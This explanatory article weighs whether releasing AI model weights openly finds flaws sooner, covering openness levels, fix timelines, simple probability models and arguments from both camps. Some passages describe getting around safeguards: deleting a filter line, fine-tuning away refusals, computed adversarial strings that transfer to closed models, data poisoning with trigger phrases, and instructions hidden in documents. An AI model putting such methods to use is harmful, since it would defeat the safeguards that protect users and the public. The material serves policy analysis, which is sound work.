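# Whether open AI development finds risks sooner, and how the AI Alliance and other open communities handle safety

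## What openness in AI includes, and what finding a risk earlier means

Openness in AI means that a developer publishes a model, or the materials behind it, so that other people can run it, study it and change it. The idea comes from open-source software, which is published under licences that let anyone read, alter and share the code. Some AI developers publish only the finished model, while others also publish the training data, the code and a record of their experiments. Supporters argue that openness makes AI safer because more people can look for dangers. They include the AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. Critics answer that nobody can take a dangerous model back once others have copied it. How far each side is right depends on what the developer published and what happens after someone finds a danger.

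### Weights, services and copies

A language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It turns text into numbers, uses arithmetic to combine them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each word fragment that could come next. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights over trillions of word fragments to improve these predictions. The developer then usually trains the model further on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions or refuses certain requests. A refusal learned this way is a pattern across many weights. Nobody can find that pattern, or a gap in it, by reading the weights as a programmer reads code, so people mostly learn what a model does by running it.

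To run a copy of a model, anyone needs only its weights and a fairly short program. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model for free.

Most people use an AI model without holding a copy of it. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. The developer can watch for abuse, block a customer, filter questions and answers, and quickly replace the model. These controls don't apply to someone who runs their own copy. Running it on their own machines can keep their data private, but it can also hide misuse from the developer. They can also examine the model's internal calculations, or change them by fine-tuning, which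 is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a neglected language, but it can also remove the model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from doing harm.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model for download later but cannot close a model once it has been released. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that itself publishes powerful models. Tse and colleagues add that running or altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, which limits who can use a copy in practice.

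### Degrees of openness

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are free of restrictions. Five degrees of access matter most in determining who can find a flaw.

| Degree | What outsiders receive | What they can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Service access | Answers to their requests | Behaviour, within the developer's limits and filters |
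| Fine-tuning access | The same, plus further training on the developer's machines | How behaviour shifts under new training, without sight of the weights |
| Downloadable weights | A complete copy | Behaviour without limits, internal calculations, the effect of removing safeguards |
| Published data and code | The copy, its training data, training code and documentation | Where a behaviour came from, and whether the developer's account of the training holds |
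| Development in public | The work while it is going on | Data choices, experiments and failures before the model is finished |

A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and others can use the model only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes data and code. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. Open development means building a model in public. It differs from the other degrees of openness more in when outsiders see the work than in how much they see, because they can object to a choice while the developer can still reverse it.

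Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 was closed for part of August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold the weights back for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. Until the release, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, which was three days early according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the technology company noze.

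Z.ai explains on the model card, the page that accompanies the download, how to run the model's 753 billion weights locally, and reports test results along with the test conditions. *GLM-5.3* reports a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in finding known software vulnerabilities, with one attempt per task and no time limit. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat that test or run a harsher one. The origin of the skill is much harder to check. Z.ai writes on the card that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training, while Axios reports that the company deliberately had the model practise such tasks. Both statements can be true, but the card lists no training data, and outsiders cannot tell from the weights alone how much of the ability came from the practice.

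Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, lets researchers investigate how a model's behaviour arose in training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published two sizes of model, with 7 and 32 billion weights, along with what they call the "model flow". This includes the roughly six trillion word fragments they selected for the main phase of training, the larger pool they drew from, the code, the training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A researcher who notices an odd behaviour can load successive checkpoints to see when it appeared, then search the data for a cause. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar release for a Swiss family of fully open models, with a separate download for each later stage of training.

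Access to training data can also expose a false result. Ettinger and colleagues describe a problem in research on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. If the test questions were in the model's earlier training data, meaningless rewards can raise its score as much as correct ones. Researchers who have the data can search it for the test questions, but those who have only the weights may mistake the higher score for learning.

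Even with full openness, the most decisive test of whether a batch of data caused a flaw is expensive, because it requires training the model again without that data. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. They also published small samples of the data for researchers with less money. The most fully open models are also not the most powerful ones. GLM-5.3 has more than twenty times as many weights as the larger Olmo 3 model.

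Marin, an open laboratory for building models, is an example of open development. Its members publish code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time. Entries in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* link to the discussion and measurements, and many end with a conclusion. One entry describes a late phase of training in which some of the model's internal scores grew out of control; the team found that adding a mathematical penalty reduced the problem. A company working in private would normally deal with such a problem without outsiders hearing of it. It is unclear whether many outsiders read Marin's records. In *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the team recalls that on most days one person kept the training of its 32-billion-weight model going.

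More access gives outsiders more to examine, but they may not examine it or find what matters. Bengio and colleagues judge that open weights make the discovery of harmful flaws more likely, but do not guarantee it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has called for more research on how much each level of access improves scrutiny.

### What people mean by "open source"

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". Bengio and colleagues consider "open-weight" more accurate for most of these models, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for example, also come with conditions that an open-source licence cannot include.

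Two standards try to define openness in AI. The Open Source AI Definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the established definition of open-source software. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not necessarily the data itself. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which sets out the Linux Foundation's standard, sorts releases into three classes by which of 17 components the developer publishes under open licences. The lowest class covers the final weights and basic documentation, the middle one adds the code and tests that let outsiders check the developer's claims, and the highest adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

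In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted four labels for how open an AI is, and asked anyone who describes an AI as "open" to state which components are available. They reserve "open weights" for models under a licence without restrictions, and use "weights available" for the rest. GLM-5.3 probably belongs in the latter group, since noze describes its licence as close to a standard permissive one except for a clause that applies above 10 billion dollars. These distinctions matter a good deal to a large company's lawyers but less for safety, because a restrictive licence does not physically stop anyone from running or altering the model.

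### The discovery-to-fix timeline

A flaw here means behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, whether or not an attacker caused it. Examples include wrong medical advice from a medical model and a safeguard that fails against a cleverly worded request. Five events occur between a flaw's origin and its removal.

1. **The flaw enters the model.** It may come from the training data or from a later stage of training. It may also arise after release: Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. The original developer may never see the altered copy.
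2. **Someone finds it.** The finder may be an employee, a researcher, a customer or a criminal.
3. **The finder tells the developer, the public or both.** A criminal has every reason to tell neither.
4. **A fix exists.** The developer, or somebody else with a copy, produces corrected weights or a filter that blocks the behaviour.
5. **Users adopt the fix.** The operator of a service can do this for everyone at once. With downloaded weights, each holder decides separately. The Hugging Face website, where developers share models, lists 37 compressed and three fine-tuned versions of GLM-5.3, and a correction to the original does not alter any of them.

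Harm may begin at any time after people start using the model, even before anyone notices the flaw, and may continue long after a fix exists.

Strictly, "finding risks earlier" refers to the interval between the first two events. The proper comparison is with the same flaw in the same model under a different form of release. Nobody can observe that directly, because once a developer has published the weights, nobody can see what would have happened if the model had stayed closed. Researchers have to compare different models or use evidence from software, and other differences between the cases can mislead them.

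An invented example shows why the later intervals matter as much. Suppose a faulty web page in the training data leads a medical model to recommend twice the safe dose of a painkiller for small children, and a thousand clinics use the model. As a closed service, the model goes live on day 0. A nurse notices and reports the error on day 90, and the company moves every clinic to a corrected version on day 100. Each clinic has run the flawed model for 100 days, for a total of 100,000 clinic-days of exposure.

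Suppose instead that the developer publishes the weights on day 0. A university group runs tens of thousands of dosage questions on its own machines, finds the error on day 20 and announces it that day. The developer posts corrected weights on day 30. Six hundred clinics install them that day, but four hundred miss the announcement and still run the old copy at the end of the year. The error is found 70 days sooner than with the closed model, but exposure over the year is 600 × 30 + 400 × 365, or 164,000 clinic-days, well above the closed model's total. With these dates, openness lowers the total only if at least about 80% of the clinics switch on day 30.

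Other details could change which approach works better. A clinic with a skilled engineer could correct its own copy on day 20 without waiting for the developer. The company running the closed service could suspend all dosage answers as soon as the nurse called. If the flaw were a way around a safeguard, the university's announcement would help attackers as well as clinics. If the developer had gathered the training data in public, a pharmacist might have spotted the faulty page before training began, and no clinic would have run the flawed model.

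Advocates of open development argue that outsiders with fuller access find more flaws, and find them sooner, than a developer's staff and invited testers. Critics argue that for the most dangerous abilities, a discovery after release comes too late because nobody can recall the copies. They also ask about a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology. Supporters of staged release argue that developers should widen access step by step, test at each step, and publish the weights only when the results meet stated conditions.

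## The case that open development finds risks sooner

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* makes the safety argument for open AI in its most general form. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, coordinated the open letter with Columbia University in October 2023, around the time of the British government's first AI safety summit. The letter has 1,821 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier. The signatories accept that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but they reply that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They hold different views on how developers should release open models, and the letter sets no conditions for doing so.

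The AI Alliance has argued more specifically that openness helps people find flaws. In 2024 comments on NIST AI 800-1, the US standards agency's draft guidance on how developers should manage the misuse of powerful models, it said that anyone can search an open model for vulnerabilities "that might be hidden in closed models", and that research on open models reveals weaknesses that all models share. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, its response to a state AI safety bill, adds that access to weights therefore improves the security of closed models too. The Alliance also appealed to the history of open-source software. *Mozilla Foundation on Trustworthy AI*, a page in its user guide, lists quick detection of bugs and vulnerabilities among the benefits of openness.

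The Alliance's statement on the California bill cites the Joint Statement and the views of 25 AI experts. The experts are probably Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, a group of 25 who wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). (Foundation models are general-purpose models that other developers build on.) Kapoor and colleagues are more guarded than the Alliance, writing that open weights allow outside evaluation of risks but do not guarantee it.

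In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia brought more than 45 researchers and practitioners together in San Francisco to work out what open AI could contribute to safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this meeting, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, and concludes that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, safeguards that many parties build, and oversight by people from more cultures. This conclusion comes from working groups and a review of existing tools. The participants did not compare how fast people find flaws in open and closed models.

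Advocates of open development argue that it finds risks sooner in four ways. More people can test a model, and those with the weights can run deeper tests. Outsiders can check a developer's claims. Public records of the data and training can expose a problem before the model is finished. These four ways require different kinds of access, so evidence for one of them may not support publishing the weights.

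### More testers

The argument from numbers has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that N people test a model independently, and that each has a probability p of finding a particular flaw. One tester misses it with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one person finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. Each of the developer's 50 skilled testers is ten times as likely as an outsider to find the flaw.

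| Testers | Calculation | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50 insiders at 1% each | 1 − 0.99^50 | About 39% |
| 5,000 independent outsiders at 0.1% each | 1 − 0.999^5,000 | About 99% |
| 5,000 outsiders who repeat one another and count as 100 | 1 − 0.999^100 | About 10% |

The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from how independent the testers are. Outsiders often run the same published tests or copy one another's tricks, and a thousand people trying the same question amount to little more than one attempt. In this example, the outsiders must count as about 500 independent testers to match the staff.

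Using a single value of p also leaves out differences in skill. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice only in Swahili, and nobody on the developer's staff speaks it. Hiring more English-speaking testers would not help. If 20 of the 5,000 outsiders use the model in Swahili, and each has a 5% chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 64%, and the other 4,980 people do not raise it. The range of skills among outsiders is therefore a stronger argument for openness than their number. Kapoor and colleagues make a version of this argument, pointing out that people from marginalised groups have repeatedly found harms in digital technology that its developers missed.

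The Alliance's statement on the California bill mentions more than a million downloads of Meta's Llama 3, but most people who download a model want to use it, so that figure gives little idea of how many looked for flaws. Those who do look need tools, and François and colleagues found that ordinary users of models can struggle to run the existing safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Many tools cover only English, and the working groups found no open benchmark specifically for child safety.

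The formula gives the chance that someone finds a flaw, but a developer can act only on a flaw that someone reports. If just one in ten of the 5,000 independent outsiders would report what they found, the chance of a report is about 39%, the same as the chance that the staff find the flaw themselves. The chance that at least one outsider finds it is still about 99%, so there is about a 60% chance that an outsider knows of the flaw and nobody has told the developer. In its comment to NIST, the AI Alliance recommends feedback channels and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), which could increase both the number of people who look for flaws and the share who report them.

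The formula also leaves out time. Insiders can start testing months before the release, so outsiders are left with the flaws that insiders missed. They have fewer flaws to find, but a fresh approach is more valuable because the insiders' methods are bad at finding the ones that remain.

This mechanism also works for closed services, because their users are outside testers too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model usually sees users' feedback and conversations, while the developer of an open one does not. A popular closed service may therefore collect more evidence of everyday failures. Open weights have the advantage when a service's restrictions interfere with testing. Hugging Face (2024), the company behind the model-sharing website, notes that automatic moderation can block researchers acting in good faith. Some studies also need the harmful answers that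 a closed service would filter out.

### Deeper tests using the weights

Outsiders who have a model's weights can run tests that a hosted service does not allow. A coalition of civil society groups and academics made this point in a letter to the US commerce secretary, R Street Institute's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The letter quotes research by Stephen Casper and colleagues saying that access to a model's inner workings lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it.

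Testers can find stronger attacks when they have a model's weights, because they can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the probability of a forbidden answer. A program can use those calculations to choose the next wording, and repeat the process thousands of times. A tester who can only use the model through a service has to guess a wording that might get past a refusal, send it, read the answer and try again.

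To interpret a model, researchers record the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer and look for patterns in them. François and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, a set of published tools for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. The tools split these numbers into patterns that people may be able to understand. Researchers hope to use such tools to detect problems that do not show up in a model's answers.

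Fine-tuning helps testers distinguish a model that cannot do something dangerous from one that merely refuses to. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may or may not be able to give a working recipe. Once a tester trains away the refusal, the model's answers show much more clearly what it can do.

Some useful tests need less than the full weights. François and colleagues mention average precision, which measures how reliably a system ranks harmful content above harmless content. Calculating it requires a numerical score for each item. Some closed services don't return these scores, but their developers could provide them without publishing the model. Hugging Face lists tests for memorised private data, hidden bias and test questions in the training data, which it says need access to anything from output probabilities to internal calculations. It also suggests that an independent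 organisation could give vetted researchers access for specific projects. The wider the range of researchers given such access, the weaker the argument that deeper tests require a public release.

Open weights still make it much easier to explore an idea without anyone's approval. Developing a new test takes many trial runs on variations of a system, and Hugging Face writes that running a model locally makes these much cheaper. Its researchers developed tests for bias in image generators on models they could run themselves, then applied the tests to commercial systems. Some attacks that researchers develop on an open model also work on closed ones. This supports the Alliance's claim that open weights help to secure both kinds of model, although criminals can also practise on an open model before attacking a closed one.

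### Independent checks on developers' claims

Developers usually publish test results with a new model, but outsiders have reasons to check them. Hugging Face describes several ways these results can mislead. A developer may choose a flattering measure, test the model on questions from its training data, or report results for a different version than the one in its product. Tse and colleagues also list finding such discrepancies as a benefit of open weights.

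These claims are hard to check through a closed service because the developer can change the model, or the hidden processing around it, at any time. If an outside laboratory gets a lower score than the company did, the company's claim may be false, or the laboratory may have tested a different version. Small differences in how a laboratory runs a test can also change the score. Two laboratories with the same downloaded weights can repeat the test under the same conditions and find out why their scores differ. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the original test.

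Researchers can check many claims about a model's behaviour with a fixed copy of the model, but to check claims about its training they also need the training data and code. For example, Kapoor and colleagues point out that a researcher has to compare a model with its training data to learn whether it merely reproduces a bias in the data or makes it stronger. Even a successful check of the weights reveals little about an app that adds its own instructions, filters or fine-tuning.

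The benchmarks themselves also need checking. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, raised this point when the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, asked for views on open weights. According to a summary in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, MLCommons argued that open weights let auditors, regulators, civil society and users help develop safety benchmarks. It added that having open data and code as well as open weights lets them see clearly what a benchmark measures.

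If a model scores well on a test for refusing to help with chemical weapons, it may have learned to recognise dangerous requests, or it may refuse any question that names a chemical. Outsiders with a copy of the model can change the questions and examine its internal calculations to find out which explanation is right. They can then improve the test for every model. Developing tests this way requires good open models, but it does not require every developer to publish its weights. MLCommons has members that publish weights and members that do not, and it sees a place for both approaches.

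### Public records before release

Public records of a model's data and training can reveal a flaw before anyone outside the project has a copy of the model, which is the best support for the claim that open development finds risks sooner. Hugging Face argues that working in public gives people more time to question design choices, while closed development followed by rapid distribution presents society with a finished product.

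Hugging Face's main examples are BigScience, an open project to build a multilingual model, and BigCode, which built models for writing software. BigCode published a "governance card" that records its funding, its main decisions and the reasons for them, how it handles personal data and cybersecurity risks, and what it paid the people who labelled its data. BigCode also removed known malware from the training data for its StarCoder 2 model, to make the model harder to fine-tune for misuse. Outsiders who learn of such a choice before training can still suggest other material to remove.

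François and colleagues connect these records with traceability, a standard practice in engineering where failures can kill. Engineers document every component and every step of production so they can find the origin of a fault. Without such records, AI developers are more exposed to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. The behaviour may appear only when a user types a particular rare phrase. In the many-testers formula, p is then close to zero for testers who ask the model ordinary questions, and thousands more of them may not help. Someone who searches the data for suspicious repeated text may have a much better chance of finding it.

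Nobody can read the trillions of word fragments in a model's training data, so searchers need some idea of what they are looking for, and most developers of open-weight models withhold the data anyway. The AI Alliance's *Open Innovation Principles for AI* asks developers to enable community scrutiny of models, datasets and benchmarks only "where possible". The Columbia working groups mostly studied safety measures that developers apply after the main training, so their proceedings offer few tools for finding problems earlier. François and colleagues also accept that auditors could get the necessary records of a closed model without the public seeing them, though outsiders would then depend on the auditors to notice and report problems.

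### Incentives to keep a risk quiet

Advocates also argue that a closed developer may find a flaw and choose not to tell anyone. Withdrawing a model from a widely used product costs money, which may discourage a company from acting on a flaw it knows about. Hugging Face adds that developers' own tests may understate a model's limits and harms, "often without explicitly setting out to do so".

Commercial pressure can also influence which tests a company runs. François and colleagues discuss red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. They warn that some developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, may prefer simple exercises that find easily fixed faults. A more realistic exercise might show that the whole system needs redesigning.

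In July 2026, twenty-five organisations, including Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face, repeated the argument about hidden failures by signing Nvidia's open letter. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they mostly offer closed models, but Anthropic did not. Many of these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. For example, Nvidia sells the processors that run downloaded models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

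*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) gives examples of what might be hidden in a closed model, including political propaganda in its answers and weaknesses in the software it writes. A company that releases a model's weights and expects outsiders to find such a flaw within weeks gains little from hiding it and risks its reputation. This could lead the company to disclose flaws earlier, even if outsiders find few themselves, as long as it believes they are looking.

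Closed developers reply that they already disclose risks and accept outside scrutiny. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, its safety tests and the problems those tests found. They also let outside evaluators, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, test some models before release. These evaluators can find a flaw before the public has used the model, while someone who downloads the weights on release day cannot.

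Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the July letter by calling for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected the assumption that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

System cards and invited evaluators weaken the argument from incentives but don't remove it. Where testing is voluntary, the company decides what to include in the card, which evaluators to invite, and how much time and access to give them. Hugging Face wants organisations with no direct relationship to the developer to have access, because an evaluator who depends on an invitation may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

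Publishing the weights does not oblige a developer to disclose its own test results either, so it can know about a flaw and keep quiet. Outsiders can look for the flaw without permission, but they lack the developer's knowledge of where to look. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that developers of open-weight models may currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage risks. The Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter, concedes in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that openness alone does not guarantee trust, and that AI still needs rigorous testing and human oversight. Brooks wants governments to permit open release unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk, but would accept a legal requirement for outside evaluation before the most capable models are released, if one proved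 necessary.

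## The case that discovery after an open release comes too late

Critics of open release mostly accept that outsiders who have the weights can find more flaws. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made an early case against open release. It agrees that a large pool of testers is valuable for exploring behaviour that even a model's developers don't understand, and that openness has so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But it warns that more capable models might help someone build a biological weapon or attack an electrical grid. It argues that for some of these models, the risks of publishing the weights may outweigh the benefits, and developers should withhold the weights, at least at first.

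In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that existing models had arguably not reached that level. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Stephen Casper and 21 co-authors infer from a similar estimate that open-weight models could soon cross critical capability thresholds. Casper's co-authors include both Seger and four of the people who wrote the main reply to her argument, so the two camps overlap.

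### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI withdrew a flawed update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. A website such as Hugging Face can remove a model's download page, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still share it.

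Restricting who may download a model does not reliably prevent this. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues point out that someone leaked the weights within about a week, and that such files are small enough to share easily and without trace.

A developer can publish corrected weights, but some users have good reasons to ignore them. Software updates usually protect the person who installs them and often add features, whereas Seger and colleagues observe that safety updates to a model often remove abilities. An artist who uses an image generator to produce nudes will not want a version that refuses, and may keep quiet about a flaw to avoid prompting a fix. Someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to update.

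The argument that an open release can't be undone is much stronger for some flaws than for others. A clinic whose model recommends the wrong dose of a drug will want the correction as soon as it hears of the problem. If a model can help design a weapon, the people who matter most are those who want that help, and corrected weights don't change the copies they already have. Discovering the flaw can still give others time to prepare. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. But this moves the work of preventing harm from the developer to people who had no say in the release.

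### Attackers with the same copy

The access that helps an outside tester also helps an attacker. Seger and colleagues describe three ways of getting around a published model's safeguards. The simplest is to remove a filter that runs alongside the model. Anyone could switch off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. An attacker can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards or to add harmful skills. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the training examples, but nobody else sees them when an attacker fine-tunes a model on their own machine.

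The remaining method is to calculate an attack from the weights. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made them obey harmful requests. The method also worked against the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Whether such a discovery does more good or harm depends on who uses the method first and how quickly the developers of the other models can respond.

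The cost of running a large model gives limited protection against misuse. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the processors needed to run it cost about $4 an hour to rent. Today's largest models need more hardware, but an attacker may need it only briefly, because one answer that identifies a critical weakness in an important computer system could be enough.

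### The loss of usage logs

A company can use the logs from its own service to find risks that testing misses, because testers have to guess what criminals will try.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one example, in which an investigation of some AI-generated social media posts uncovered a much larger operation to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute's website contained academic work copied under the wrong names and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts, which came from Russia, and thought the campaign had reached fairly small audiences.

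Another case would have been hard to recognise from published material alone. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things. But much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. A search of its publications for AI-written text would therefore have found little, whereas OpenAI could examine the operatives' accounts.

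If the operatives had used an open-weight model, its developer would have had no accounts to examine or ban. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the developer by default does not see how the model is used, even when people run it on rented machines or through a specialist model-hosting company. Such a company knows which model it is running and could help the developer watch for misuse, but users who want to avoid monitoring can run the model elsewhere.

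Researchers are working on partial substitutes, including tests that show whether one model was derived from another. Casper and colleagues write that mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. Even a complete map would show only which models people had altered and shared, not what they did with them in private.

Logs have weaknesses too. A request to find security holes in a program may come from a thief or from the program's owner, and the company may guess wrong about which. The company also decides alone what to investigate and whom to tell. A customer who loses an account can move to an open-weight model, so the logs of closed services may capture a smaller share of misuse as open models improve.

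### A race between discovery and repair

A slow fix can cancel out the benefit of finding a risk early, as it did for the clinics with the faulty dosage advice. Openness can also help attackers work faster, and a simple model shows how these effects combine.

Suppose defenders find a particular flaw at a rate of *d* per year and attackers find it at a rate of *a* per year, at random and independently of each other. A rate of 1 means an average wait of one year. Once defenders find the flaw, a fix takes *T* years to reach users. Attackers who find the flaw before the fix reaches users exploit it immediately.

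Attackers find the flaw first with probability a/(a + d). Defenders find it first with probability d/(a + d), but attackers then have another T years to look, and find it in that time with probability 1 − e^(−aT). The total chance of an attack before the fix is:

a/(a + d) + [d/(a + d)] × (1 − e^(−aT))

Nobody has measured these rates for a real model, so the numbers in the table are only illustrative.

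| Case | d | a | Time to fix | Chance of attack before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow discovery | 1 | 0.2 | One week | About 17% |
| Both sides five times as fast | 5 | 1 | One week | About 18% |
| Both sides five times as fast | 5 | 1 | One year | About 69% |
| Only defenders five times as fast | 5 | 0.2 | One week | About 4% |
| Only defenders five times as fast | 5 | 0.2 | One year | About 21% |

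With d = 5, defenders working alone would find the flaw in about ten weeks on average instead of a year. If attackers speed up by the same factor, the risk does not fall, and a slow fix raises it to 69%. Even if defenders found the flaw on the day of release, attackers who take a year on average to find it would have a 63% chance of doing so during the year before the fix arrived.

In the last two rows, publication helps only the defenders, which is the best case for openness. The risk then falls sharply if the fix is quick. If the fix takes a year, the risk is still slightly higher than in the first row, where defenders are five times slower but the fix takes only a week.

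The formula also assumes that attackers search no faster after defenders find the flaw, but a public announcement shows attackers where to look. If that tripled their rate from 1 to 3 per year, the 18% in the second row would become about 21%, and the 69% in the third row would become about 96%. The operator of a closed service can often install a fix before announcing the flaw, but the developer of an open-weight model has to tell people about a fix to get them to install it.

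If attackers are using their own copy, T never ends. The formula then gives a probability of 100%, however fast the defenders are, because attackers will eventually find the flaw and no fix will stop them.

Seger and colleagues discuss the same race without the mathematics, using five factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Two affect how much publication helps each side: whether people would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they can apply it. The other three mostly affect how long a fix takes: how many extra people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

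These factors usually favour defenders in ordinary software, where a programmer can often fix a fault completely and send out the fix automatically. AI models are harder to fix. For example, a model may be unable to distinguish its user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a document, and no small correction solves this. Seger and colleagues conclude that publishing AI models favours attackers more than publishing software does, but only tentatively, because the balance differs between models and uses.

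### The reply from marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues agree that nobody can reverse a release, but they reply that this is weak evidence of how much harm the release adds. If criminals can already get the same help from a search engine or a closed model, a permanent copy of an open model may change very little.

In October 2023, MIT researchers reported that open language models could give a malicious user information relevant to creating a pandemic, and recommended that developers avoid spreading model weights. Kapoor and colleagues object that the study did not compare the models with information on the internet. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better at finding the necessary information than people with only the internet. Those results apply to the models of the time and to finding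 information, not to making a biological weapon.

Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step analysis adapted from computer security. The table shows each step and how they applied it in early 2024 to the use of AI to find weaknesses in software.

| Step | What the analyst should establish | Answer for finding software weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states use AI to search for weaknesses |
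| Existing risk | The danger without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one weakness |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Several layers of protection, defenders' own searches, bug bounties |
| Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model; closed services also struggle to recognise misuse |
| Ease of defence | How well defenders can respond to the added risk | AI improves defenders' tools, and they have better access to their own systems |
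| Uncertainty and assumptions | What has to remain true | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them, and stronger models do not greatly change the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and plausible defences seemed difficult. The method can therefore support arguments against openness as well as for it.

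When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk, including Seger and colleagues' paper, which Kapoor's team assessed on cyberattacks. An incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot show by itself that open models make society less safe. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives. Casper and colleagues also accept that nobody knows how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

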